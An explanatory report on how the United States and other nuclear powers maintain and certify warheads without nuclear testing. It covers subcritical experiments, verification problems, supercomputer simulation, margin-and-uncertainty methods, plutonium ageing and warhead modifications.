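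At first, the team fired each experiment in a new alcove cut into the tunnel wall, then sealed the alcove and filled it with grout to trap the plutonium. Later they lowered each experiment into its own small shaft in the tunnel floor. Today they place the explosive and the plutonium in a steel vessel inside a chamber called the zero room. After the shot, they move the vessel to the end of a tunnel and seal it in permanently, so they can reuse the room and its instruments.

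Because the room was reusable, it was worth installing expensive equipment beside it. In 2003 the laboratory added Cygnus, a pair of pulsed X-ray machines that were intended for a single experiment but are still the laboratory's main source of images.

The United States had run 28 subcritical experiments by 2014 and ran only six more in the following decade. *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024) reported that the thirty-fourth took place on 14 May 2024. It was the first plutonium shot in Nimble, a series run by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which had originally planned the shot for spring 2022. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication covering the weapons complex, reported that the underground laboratory had spent much of 2022 in "cold standby".

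The pace is slow partly because each experiment now takes so much work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025) reports that some take more than five years from start to finish. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories, announced the May 2024 shot, it said it planned to carry out such experiments more often (NNSA, 2024).

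Whether it has done so is unclear. Site officials expected the next experiment in April 2025, but the agency's acting head would not tell reporters whether it had happened. In November 2025, ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025) still described the May 2024 experiment as the last one publicly known. Energy secretary Chris Wright had just said that the "tests" President Trump had ordered would be "noncritical explosions", roughly the kind of experiment the laboratory had been conducting since 1997.

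### The new machines and their cost

Cygnus produces medium-energy X-rays, which are too weak to clearly show the last stages of an implosion, when the metal is densest. In 2014 the weapons laboratories and the NNSA concluded that they needed to know more about plutonium in those stages. The resulting project, Enhanced Capabilities for Subcritical Experiments, will add two machines, Scorpius and ZEUS.

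Scorpius is an accelerator about 120 metres long that will fire four pulses of electrons to make a sequence of X-ray images. Gibson reports that it will let scientists examine full weapon assemblies. Engineers have to build it in pieces that fit in the mine's lift, where the clearance is less than an inch in places.

*Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, gives the latest figures for the accelerator and for the tunnels, power and cooling it needs.

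| Part of the Scorpius project | First official cost | Estimate in 2025 | First official finish | Estimated finish in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and detectors | $1.8 billion | About $2.2 billion | May 2030 | January 2033 |
| Tunnels and support systems | $560 million | $830 million | December 2026 | November 2029 |

Together the two parts will cost about $3 billion. The NNSA has formally approved the new figures for the tunnels, but the accelerator's figures were still awaiting a review. Resignations at the department had delayed that review, and officials expected it in early 2026.

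Some of the increase came from work left out of the accelerator's first budget, such as integrating and testing the equipment and storing it until installation. The NNSA asked for $125 million less than planned in 2025 because it had more urgent needs. A dispute over the tunnels' fire extinguishing system stopped design work for four months, and the agency later dropped the system. The first official dates were already later than officials had hoped in 2014, when they wanted to finish the underground works by 2023.

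The delays matter because warhead programmes use the results of these experiments. Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, told Congress in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that the W87-1 warhead is due to enter production in the early 2030s. A machine that starts work in 2033 may come too late to influence it. Williams requested $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the wider programme that funds these experiments.

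ZEUS, which Los Alamos expects to have working within a few years, will instead send a burst of neutrons through the plutonium as the explosive compresses it. The neutrons will split some nuclei, releasing gamma rays, and a detector will record how quickly the gamma rays fade. Specialists call this a neutron-diagnosed experiment.

The rate at which the signal fades shows the multiplication factor *k*. Von Hippel reports that the planned experiments would reach a *k* of about 0.95, with about ten billion fissions in total. At that *k*, each fission the burst starts leads to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 fissions, counting itself, so the burst must start about 500 million. If a generation lasts ten billionths of a second, the signal falls to 60 percent of its starting value after ten generations, or 100 billionths of a second. At *k* = 0.90 it would fall to 35 percent in the same time, a difference that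 is easy to measure.

Scientists can work out from *k* how far the explosive has compressed the plutonium, because neutrons are less likely to escape from denser metal. X-ray images show where the metal is, whereas a neutron-diagnosed experiment shows how close it comes to a self-sustaining reaction. The gap between 0.95 and 1 is a safety margin that has to cover the uncertainty in *k*, which the experiment is meant to measure.

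### What other nuclear powers do

France and Britain share a facility for hydrodynamic experiments called Epure, at Valduc in Burgundy. They agreed to build it in a 2010 treaty, which also set up a joint centre at Aldermaston in England to develop the technology. Each country can run its own experiments at Valduc and keep the results to itself. Sharing the facility saves each of them the cost of a separate set of X-ray machines. British scientists also work with the Americans, and in 2022 took part in a preparatory experiment for the Nimble series at Livermore.

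Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia's atomic energy ministry acknowledged subcritical experiments on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya in the late 1990s and around 2000, but Russia does not publish a running count as the United States does. Most of the recent information comes from satellite images, which show Russia expanding its facilities there.

The best early information about Lop Nor, the test site in China's western desert, came from visitors. Von Hippel writes that Los Alamos physicists went there ten times between 1990 and 2001. Since then outsiders have had to rely on satellite images and US government statements. In 2020 the State Department said it was concerned about extensive digging at Lop Nor, possible preparations to operate year-round, the use of chambers to contain explosions, and a lack of openness.

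The list is weak evidence of cheating, because most of it also applies to the American test site in Nevada. The Americans have been digging tunnels there for Scorpius, and they conduct every plutonium experiment inside a steel vessel. Satellite images from 2023 showed new construction at the Russian, Chinese and American sites. The clearest difference is that the United States explains in some detail what its tunnels are for.

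### Why a permitted experiment can look like a banned one

A hydronuclear test needs much the same preparation as a subcritical experiment: a tunnel or a strong vessel, explosives, plutonium, cables and a team of weapons scientists. Von Hippel writes that a hydronuclear test, like a neutron-diagnosed subcritical experiment, uses a burst of neutrons fired when the plutonium is most compressed. The main difference is that *k* is then slightly above 1 in the banned test and slightly below 1 in the permitted experiment, which satellite imagery cannot show.

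Seismometers do not help much either. A hydronuclear test typically releases less nuclear energy than a kilogram of chemical explosive. The test ban organisation's network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes, at least 500,000 times as much. The chemical explosive also shakes the ground in both kinds of experiment. A sealed vessel keeps in the radioactive gases that might otherwise reach a monitoring station.

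The United States is trying to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to study the signals such tests produce (NNSA, 2026). Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment*, reported that the experiment focused on decoupled explosions, which a state can muffle by firing them in a large underground cavity. Better detection of muffled explosions would make it harder to hide tests with yields of many tonnes, but would do little to reveal hydronuclear tests, which are too small to need muffling.

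In the magazine *Physics Today* in 2020, von Hippel placed neutron-diagnosed experiments between the clearly permitted and the clearly forbidden. Britain and Russia described the permitted work more narrowly than the United States did. So did Serge Vinçon, a French senator, who said in 1998 that the treaty allowed "cold" and subcritical tests with "no nuclear chain reaction".

The American position is defensible. The United States said publicly in 1997, well before anyone planned ZEUS, that its permitted work might release some nuclear energy. A rule against any fission would also be impossible to keep, since plutonium fissions spontaneously. Still, a Russian or Chinese official could fairly point out that the United States is deliberately starting chain reactions in compressed plutonium while accusing others of doing so.

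Von Hippel is plausibly right that a cheat could get similar data for much less money, because simple detectors can record the strong signal from a growing reaction. But the comparison fits ZEUS better than Scorpius, because a hydronuclear test would not by itself provide X-ray images. The JASON scientists thought such tests would be of little use for maintaining a well-tested arsenal, which limits what a cheat would gain. Still, the laboratories evidently value related data, since they are spending billions of dollars to obtain it lawfully.

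### What inspectors could measure, and why they do not

Von Hippel proposed that the nuclear powers let inspectors examine the containment vessels after an experiment. Neutrons from fission turn some atoms in the steel into other isotopes, many of them radioactive. Inspectors could measure these isotopes to estimate the number of fissions and therefore the yield.

In most cases the difference would be enormous. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a hydronuclear test with a yield of one kilogram involves about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ fissions, 13 million times the ten billion planned for a neutron-diagnosed experiment. A kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium undergoes ten billion spontaneous fissions in about four days, but it would need some 140,000 years to match the hydronuclear test. Inspectors would therefore not need a precise measurement. They might not need to be present on the day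 of the experiment either, since the United States leaves its vessels in the tunnels and some of the traces last for years.

The method counts fissions, but the ban depends on whether the reaction sustained itself. A supercritical reaction that starts from a few neutrons and stops early can involve fewer fissions than a lawful experiment that starts with a large burst of neutrons. An inspector who found very few traces could rule out a test with a yield equivalent to a kilogram of TNT, or even a gram, but could not prove that *k* had stayed below 1.

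Detectors running during the experiment could settle that by showing whether the gamma rays were fading or growing. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, told a conference in Vienna that the United States was open to an arrangement in which countries would observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. But the visitors could also learn from a detailed record of the gamma rays how the host's plutonium compresses, which is what the host's scientists are trying to find out. Both sides would have to agree on, and trust, equipment that shows only whether the reaction grew or faded.

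An arrangement of this kind would cover only declared experiments at known sites, so it could not rule out a secret test in another tunnel. It would still be useful, because most of the suspicion falls on those sites, and a state that opened its declared work to inspection would have fewer places to hide a banned test.

The obstacles so far have been mainly political. Russia refuses access to Novaya Zemlya until the United States ratifies the treaty. China let the Los Alamos physicists in and expected a visit in return, but when its delegation arrived in the United States, the Department of Energy barred it from the Nevada site and briefed it at Livermore instead. Von Hippel says China has since shown no interest in transparency unless the United States goes first.

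In November 2023 the United States took experts from outside government into the zero room and answered questions about Cygnus. A tour can show what a machine is capable of, but not what *k* an earlier experiment reached. The treaty provides for voluntary visits by its own organisation's staff, but only once it is in force. In December 2025 the Arms Control Association urged the five recognised nuclear powers to begin technical talks on measures at the old test sites without waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

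## Supercomputer simulation and the certification of untested warheads

The test ban allows no experiment that takes a warhead to its full yield, so computer codes have to simulate the growing chain reaction, boosting, and the burning of the second stage. The United States has depended on these codes since its last nuclear test, in September 1992. The following year, Congress and President Clinton ordered a Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the country's nuclear weapons capabilities without testing, according to the Congressional Research Service, though nobody knew then whether it would work.

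Péczeli and Goodwin (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, call the older method "cut and try". Designers built a device, exploded it, and altered it if it failed. When one warhead failed a test catastrophically during development, the test did not reveal why. The designers raised the yield enough for the next test to succeed, but the flaw stayed in the weapon for years, until stewardship tools exposed the cause. George Miller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, says there were never enough tests to cover every condition a weapon might meet, so certification always rested partly on calculation and judgement.

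### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with surveillance, in which technicians withdraw some warheads from service each year, take them apart, and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. Sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. A sample of 22 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one faulty warhead if one in ten has the fault (1 − 0.9²²), but a 20 percent chance if one in a hundred has it.

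When technicians find something unexpected, investigators measure it and work out whether it matters. Subcritical and hydrodynamic experiments show how changed materials behave under pressure. The laboratories also age some parts artificially and test others until they fail. Designers then put the measurements into codes that calculate the explosion stage by stage.

The laboratories can check their codes against real explosions only by using the archive of more than 1,000 past tests. Designers simulate a device that exploded decades ago and compare the result with the recorded data. The National Research Council's *Review of the DOE National Security Labs' Use of Archival Nuclear Test* (2009) lists this among the uses of the archive, along with the yearly assessment and the investigation of faults.

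The archive also supplies numbers that theory cannot. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, from the same period, explains that the codes contain four adjustable parameters, called knobs, for processes that nobody understands well enough to calculate from physics alone. Designers set the knobs so that the results match old tests and experiments on similar devices. The council wrote that the four knobs together represent the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

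At the end of the cycle, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, assess the warheads in writing and say whether the country needs to resume testing. The commander of US nuclear forces gives a separate view, and the secretaries of energy and defence report to the president. In 2019 the NNSA announced the twenty-third consecutive year of certification without a nuclear test. The Clinton administration had promised to consider leaving the treaty if even one director could no longer maintain the arsenal without testing.

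### A millionfold increase in computing speed

The programme needed computers more than a million times faster than those of 1995. American industry built them, though it had been unclear whether it could. The table shows the speeds of leading machines at the three laboratories on the standard benchmark.

| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
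| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2026 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

El Capitan, which Livermore unveiled in November 2024, was the world's fastest computer until June 2026, when the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking (2026) put China's LineShine first, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. China's weapons scientists have only 45 of their own nuclear tests to check simulation codes against, whether or not they use LineShine.

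Weapons codes need such fast computers because they divide a weapon into small cells and advance the calculation in short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the code usually has to halve the time step as well, so the work grows sixteenfold. A computer a million times faster therefore allows cells only about 32 times narrower. Fine detail matters most where turbulence mixes materials, and the National Research Council thought it critical to model this mixing in three dimensions instead of one or two.

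Trinity, a supercomputer of the mid-2010s, ran the first large, highly complex three-dimensional simulations at realistic resolution, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026). The biggest runs still take months. According to the laboratory's *ATS-5* page, Los Alamos plans to start classified work in March 2028 on a new machine, Mission, which should finish these runs in days. The page lists ageing defects, manufacturing defects and new materials among the subjects the simulations will cover.

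Los Alamos will also use Mission for machine learning to support the design, assessment and certification of warheads. One section will train models with more than 500 billion parameters and another will run advanced models. The laboratory already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on another supercomputer, Venado, and expects AI agents to shorten some tasks from months to minutes (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Livermore uses machine learning to optimise alloys and 3D-printed materials. These tools may let designers explore many more options, but a model trained on a weapons code's output will also reproduce the code's errors.

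The Clinton administration committed about $4.5 billion to stewardship for fiscal year 1999, or nearly $9 billion at 2026 prices, and promised $45 billion over ten years during the 1999 Senate debate on the treaty. The Department of Energy (2025) put the NNSA's whole budget at $24.1 billion for 2025 and requested $30.0 billion for 2026. The NNSA budget also covers naval reactors, non-proliferation work and new factories, so certification accounts for only part of it.

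### What laser fusion adds

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a fuel capsule about two millimetres across. The recoil squeezes the deuterium and tritium inside until they fuse.

On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time a laboratory fusion experiment had produced more energy than the laser delivered to the target. The fuel had ignited, as heat from the first fusion reactions drove many more. Weapons scientists could now check their codes against data from burning fusion fuel, which they could previously study only in nuclear tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports a record of 8.6 megajoules in April 2025. The laboratory uses ignition shots to gather data for certification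 and to check that weapons would survive hostile conditions, and has also tested how well samples of weapons-grade plutonium survive them.

The ignition shot did not test a warhead, because the capsule holds less than a milligram of fuel and has no plutonium primary to set it off. The shot therefore could not show whether an ageing primary would still reach its full yield. It also did not make the facility a source of power, since the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, far more than the fusion released.

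The delay in reaching ignition also shows that simulations can be wrong. Livermore planned to achieve ignition by 2012 and its codes predicted success, but the early shots fell far short and the work took another ten years. The scientists could correct their designs and fire again. Warhead designers under a test ban can't check their codes by detonating the weapon, so they might never discover a similar error.

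The record shot released as much energy as two kilograms of TNT, slightly more than the hydronuclear tests that the United States once wanted to exempt. It was still lawful because the fusion capsule contains no fissile material that could sustain a chain reaction. Livermore is planning an upgrade that could raise the yield above 30 megajoules, or about seven kilograms of TNT.

### How margins and uncertainties become a judgement

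In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to combine all this evidence. GAO found that by 2006 the NNSA had endorsed it as the principal way to assess and certify warheads. Péczeli and Goodwin compare it to designing a suspension bridge. Engineers estimate the worst combination of traffic, corrosion and weather the bridge will face, then make it strong enough to leave room for error, without loading the finished bridge until it collapses.

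In a warhead, the primary has to deliver a minimum yield to the second stage. If it delivers too little, the second stage fails completely, and most of the weapon's energy is lost. Designers call this a performance gate. They compare the lowest primary yield they expect in normal use, *V*, with the minimum the second stage needs, *T*:

*M* = *V* − *T*

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂

*M* is the margin. *U*₁ is how far the true yield might fall below *V*, and *U*₂ is how far the true minimum might lie above *T*. Confidence is the ratio *M*/*U*. In a hypothetical example, the second stage needs 100 units and the primary should deliver at least 120.

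| Situation | *V* | *T* | *M* | *U* | *M*/*U* | *M* − *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 120 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| After better data halve the uncertainty | 120 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| After ageing reduces the yield | 112 | 100 | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 7 |

Better data double the confidence ratio from 2 to 4 without any change to the weapon. Ageing then makes the weapon worse and lowers the ratio to 2.4, which is still higher than at the start. The gap left after subtracting the uncertainty, however, is now 7, down from 10 at the start. One therefore cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the warhead has improved or is only better understood. The National Research Council warned against relying on one or a few such ratios.

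Engineers can also increase the margin by replacing the bottle of tritium used for boosting. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so they track *M*/*U* as the gas ages to decide when to do this.

The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because *U* is an estimate. In 2009 they had not agreed on what *U* should mean. If *U*₂ is one standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, there is a 16 percent chance that the true minimum lies above *T* + *U*₂. If *U*₂ is two standard deviations, the chance is about 2 percent. Switching from the first convention to the second halves a warhead's ratio, for example from 2 to 1.

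The value of a second warhead also depends on whether the uncertainty concerns individual warheads or all of them. If loose manufacturing means that nine warheads in ten work, using two against the same target gives a 99 percent chance that at least one will. But if the doubt concerns the physics they share, with a 90 percent chance that all work and a 10 percent chance that none do, the chance stays at 90 percent however many are used. Errors in a simulation code create this shared risk, and ageing could too if it affects a whole warhead type.

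### How fast plutonium ages

Plutonium matters most to the margins because the pit, the core of the primary, is so hard to replace. Florick (1996) noted in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* that most American warheads had a design life of 20 years. Until the 1990s, new types usually replaced old ones before they reached that age. Los Alamos made 31 pits between 2007 and 2011, but nearly all the others in the arsenal came from Rocky Flats and are at least 37 years old.

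In 2006 the JASON scientists, who had studied low-yield testing in 1995, found that most types of primary would last at least 100 years. In 2019 they were more cautious, and in a two-page letter they urged the government to re-establish pit production "expeditiously". Officials used the letter to help justify their plans for new factories.

The latest study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is more reassuring. It concludes that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes do not call present weapons performance into question. Tests before 2010 showed no relevant deterioration, partly because the metal repairs some of its own radiation damage. Scientists have since seen some effects of ageing in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. The study defines a pit's lifetime as ending when ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, so the same metal can have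 different lifetimes in different weapons.

Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, reports that in August the NNSA released the summary but not the full study. Opponents of new pit factories welcomed the summary. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the scientist Dylan Spaulding argues that the new pits are really for new warheads. The summary weakens the claim that ageing makes replacement urgent. But JASON also recommends building the capacity to make pits in case ageing causes problems later, so its findings do not show that the country can do without a factory.

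The laboratories expect to update their assessment of each weapon by fiscal year 2030. JASON wants them to do subcritical experiments with the new machines in Nevada by then if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. The Scorpius X-ray machine is not expected until 2033, which leaves little time for further delay. JASON also warns against drawing conclusions about ageing from old data collected for other purposes.

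### How far the codes can be trusted

The National Academies reviewed the programme in 2002 and 2012, and concluded both times that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests. They were more confident in 2012, when they found that stewardship had been "more successful than was anticipated in 1999" and saw no technical problem that could not be solved with existing skills.

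The National Research Council's evaluation of quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) called the method sound and valuable but found large gaps in how the laboratories estimated uncertainty. They mostly varied a code's inputs and watched how the output changed, which reveals little about errors in the code itself. The codes left out some physical processes and modelled others only roughly. The laboratories also did not estimate the error that comes from dividing the simulated weapon into cells, so they could mistake a numerical error for a gap in the physics. Faster computers have since eased the resolution problem, but they cannot add physical processes that the codes leave out.

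The council's hardest problem was judging calculations for untested devices. Agreement with old tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because designers adjust the code's parameters to obtain it. A code may reproduce a hundred old explosions and still be wrong about a design that differs from all of them. The council knew of no clear way to measure how close a new design is to the tested ones, or to tell whether the code's errors will be similar. In the invented example, a warhead with a calculated margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 4 could fail if the true uncertainty were 25 instead of 5.

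Sceptics argue that even the existing arsenal is gradually developing this problem. Each repair or replacement part changes a warhead slightly, and after many changes it may no longer closely resemble the tested version. Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, told the Senate in 1999 that testing was the only assurance that the weapons would work. John Hopkins and David Sharp, two retired Los Alamos scientists, wrote in 2018 that the scientific basis for assessing the weapons was eroding and that the United States should resume testing to check the codes.

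Péczeli and Goodwin reply that most weapons scientists disagree. They describe a second problem from the testing era, when nuclear tests appeared to violate a basic law of physics. For decades designers could measure the effect but not explain it. A younger scientist eventually solved the problem with hydrodynamic tests, laser experiments and simulation. Goodwin ran Livermore's weapons programme from 2001 to 2013, so he is defending his own work, but the example is good evidence that stewardship can uncover physics that testing did not. The yearly certifications are weaker evidence, because no one has ever checked them with a nuclear explosion.

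The loss of experience is harder to dismiss. The council expected certification to depend on expert judgement, especially that of weapon designers, for the foreseeable future. In 1999 six former defence secretaries warned that after 30 years without testing, the country would rely on people who had never designed or tested a weapon. The country has now gone 34 years without a test, and about 70 percent of Livermore's staff have worked there for less than ten years.

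Whether a new warhead can be certified without testing depends largely on how far its design departs from tested ones. In 1997 Bruce Tarter, then Livermore's director, thought it unlikely that an entirely new warhead could meet the standards of the time without testing, although some changes to tested designs might. Paul Robinson, the head of Sandia, told the Senate in 1999 that the United States was in practice limited to concepts it had already tested. He added that many tested designs had never become weapons and could provide new military capabilities.

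The National Research Council similarly concluded in 2009 that a new warhead "close" enough to tested designs could in principle be certified without a nuclear test, but that the laboratories needed a more mature method and a way to measure closeness. The question arose from the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposal for new designs with larger margins. The government was confident it could certify these designs without testing, but Congress cut off funding.

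Livermore says in its 2026 report that modern experiments and simulations have let the laboratories design and certify "all-new weapons" with confidence.

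## What weapons states have changed without nuclear tests

Livermore has not yet had to prove its claim about "all-new weapons". As far as the public record shows, the United States has not deployed a warhead with an untested nuclear design since it stopped testing in 1992. But it has rebuilt, modified or started to replace nearly every type of warhead it kept, and some of the resulting warheads can do things their predecessors could not.

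How much of this is new depends on the definition. Péczeli and Goodwin describe one that Paul Brown of Livermore and Thomas Scheber of Los Alamos used in the late 1990s, when they were studying what the treaty would allow. Brown and Scheber called a warhead new if it had never been in the stockpile and its "physics package", the part that produces the nuclear explosion, had never been tested. Refurbished and remanufactured warheads did not count as new. Brown and Scheber conceded that a wide range of work lies between these extremes, and most of the disputed American work falls in that range.

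| Kind of change | US warhead | What is different | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life extension | W80-4 | Rebuilt warhead for a new air-launched cruise missile | First complete warhead due by September 2027 |
| New capability from a tested explosive | B61-12 | Guided tail on an older bomb | Production finished in December 2024 |
| New capability from a tested explosive | B61-13 | Guided bomb with a much higher yield | In production since May 2025 |
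| New capability from a tested explosive | W76-2 | 8 kilotons instead of 90 | On submarines since about 2020 |
| New combination of tested components | W87-1 | Newly built replacement for an older land-based missile warhead | Production due in the early 2030s |
| New combination of tested components | W93 | Additional submarine missile warhead | Production due in the mid-2030s |
| New nuclear design | Reliable Replacement Warhead | Larger performance margins | Cancelled |

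### Old explosives, new capabilities

In a life extension, technicians take a warhead apart, replace its aged parts, and return it to service, usually with its original plutonium. The W80-4 is the main current example. According to NNSA's *Learn more about Nuclear Stockpile*, the factories had made all the components planned for the year by October 2026. Williams told Congress that a similar programme for the W88, a submarine warhead, delivered its last unit in December 2025.

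A life extension can also change what a weapon can do. Aircraft have carried the B61 bomb since the 1960s, and the Obama administration promised in 2010 that life extensions would not create new military capabilities. Yet the life-extended B61-12 has a tail that steers it to its target, which earlier versions lacked. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024) lists it as a guided bomb and notes that the F-35A, a stealth fighter, was technically certified in October 2023 to carry it.

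Better guidance can let a bomb with a lower yield destroy the same target. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb that lands half as far from a buried bunker needs about an eighth of the yield to destroy it. Outside analysts put the maximum yield of the B61-12 at 50 kilotons and that of an older version, the B61-7, at 360. The cube root of 360/50 is about 1.9, so the smaller bomb can match the larger one against a hard target if it lands about half as far away.

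Accuracy helps less against targets spread over a wide area, which is part of the official case for the B61-13. Defense Daily describes the bomb as a higher-yield variant that would replace the B61-7, and Williams said it gives the president more options against "certain harder and large-area military targets". The first bomb was finished in May 2025, almost a year early. By September 2026, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had made all the second stages for the production run.

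Fuzes can have a similar effect. When the United States extended the life of the W76, its most numerous submarine warhead, engineers added a fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion during the final descent. A warhead that would otherwise fly past its target can now explode above it. The independent analysts Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol calculated in 2017 that this roughly tripled the missiles' ability to destroy hardened silos. The change required no nuclear test because the nuclear explosive stayed the same.

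The W76-2 involved a change to the explosive. *United States nuclear weapons 2022* (2022) lists its yield as 8 kilotons, compared with 90 for the version it came from, and estimates that the navy has about 25. The government has not published how engineers lowered the yield, but most outside analysts think they kept the primary and stopped the second stage from contributing. If so, the designers were relying on a primary that the United States had tested many times, and the weapon became simpler. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates delivery to fiscal year 2020, two years after the Trump administration announced the idea.

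### New warheads from tested parts

The W87-1 comes closer to being a new weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* explains that in 2018 the NNSA abandoned plans for a common warhead for land- and sea-based missiles and decided to replace the ageing W78 with a new variant of the W87. It will go on the Sentinel, a future land-based missile, at a cost of about $16 billion. The primary follows a design that the United States tested before 1992, but the plutonium cores will be new ones from Los Alamos. No nuclear test has covered the process used to make them, so the laboratories rely on other kinds of tests.

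The W93 is the first newly numbered American warhead type since the Cold War. The NNSA says it will draw on deployed and previously tested designs and need no explosive test, much as Paul Robinson of Sandia predicted in 1999. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the W93 will enter development engineering in fiscal year 2027 at a cost of $1.1 billion for the year, up from $807 million. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) commits the agency to producing the W80-4, W87-1 and W93 while sustaining the stockpile without underground explosive testing.

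Britain is developing its own replacement warhead, Astraea, in parallel with the W93, because both will fly on American-made Trident missiles. The British government expects Astraea to enter service in the 2030s and to be the country's first warhead developed without nuclear tests. Although Britain has carried out only 45 tests, it is a poor example of a state working with little data, because it conducted 24 of them jointly with the United States and has exchanged design information with American laboratories since 1958.

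France was the first to make major changes to its warheads without nuclear tests. Its current aircraft warhead entered service in 2009 and its submarine warhead in 2016, and the French atomic energy commission says it guaranteed their performance by simulation. Both descend from a deliberately "robust" design, with large margins that make it tolerant of small changes. France proved that design in its final Pacific tests in 1995 and 1996, which provoked boycotts around the world but made it possible to do without tests afterwards. This supports the view that simulation is enough to develop a new weapon from a tested concept, but it does not show that simulation can replace testing the concept.

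The Reliable Replacement Warhead programme of the mid-2000s would have gone further by introducing new warhead designs without nuclear tests. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy wanted larger margins so that ageing and small manufacturing differences would matter less, and they promised designs "firmly based on previous nuclear test experience". Péczeli and Goodwin take the programme as evidence that the laboratories were confident they could certify new designs without testing, but Congress ended the funding before they had to certify one.

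The US government is now trying again on a shorter schedule. Williams said the NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. A team set up in 2025 aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver a usable weapon within another two. The fiscal year 2027 budget request would raise funding for this kind of work from $305 million to $499 million. Liang finds hints of three new weapons in the request: an air-delivered weapon (probably a bomb for destroying deep bunkers), a warhead called WXX, and a future sea-based warhead. It is unclear from the documents whether any of them would have a new nuclear design. Because four years is much shorter than the W87-1's schedule, the first weapons will probably put a tested explosive in a new casing.

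### What is known about Russia and China

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025. Most of the visible change is in missiles, aircraft and warhead numbers, which the test ban does not restrict. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The warheads are much harder to see. Péczeli and Goodwin report that Russia has shown interest in very low yields and China in lighter warheads, so that one missile can carry several. Neither government publishes anything like the American budget documents, and outsiders cannot tell from a missile on parade whether the warhead inside is a new design. China kept testing until July 1996 and may have finished a lighter design before it stopped, so a lighter Chinese warhead would not prove that China had cheated.

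Washington has accused Russia of secret nuclear testing but has offered little public evidence. Robert Ashley, an intelligence chief, made the charge in 2019, but when a reporter asked whether Russia was actually conducting such tests, he replied that it had "the capability". In 2020 the State Department went beyond earlier suspicions and wrote that Russia had conducted experiments that "created nuclear yield", but it published no data. The Arms Control Association notes that the government's annual compliance reports have added no detail since 2021. Péczeli and Goodwin also cite George Miller, the former Livermore director, who said that Russian laboratory officials regarded any undetectable test as permitted. This is a second-hand account of the officials' attitude and does not show that a test took place.

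The public evidence is too limited to show whether Russia or China has fielded a new nuclear design since 1996. Claims that they have overtaken the United States through secret tests rest mostly on classified information that nobody outside government can check.

### What the ban has held back

The ban most clearly affects states that have tested little. A country can build a crude fission bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the Hiroshima weapon. The next steps are boosting and then the two-stage thermonuclear weapon, which give more yield for less weight. The 2002 National Academy of Sciences study examined how far tests of different sizes would advance a country through these steps. The table gives its findings for subcritical experiments and for tests too large to hide easily.

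| Work carried out | Little testing experience | Much testing experience |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiments only | Simple, bulky, inefficient fission weapons | The same, plus limited insights into boosted designs |
| Tests of up to 20 kilotons | Low-yield boosted weapons and eventually some low-yield thermonuclear weapons | The same weapons, with full testing of some primaries |
| Tests above 20 kilotons | Eventually, fully tested boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New configurations of both |

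Simulation is least useful to the states that most need a substitute for testing. Designers adjust their codes to match the results of past tests, and a country that has run few tests has little data to use. Even with a supercomputer, it might simulate a thermonuclear weapon in great detail and still have no good reason to believe the result.

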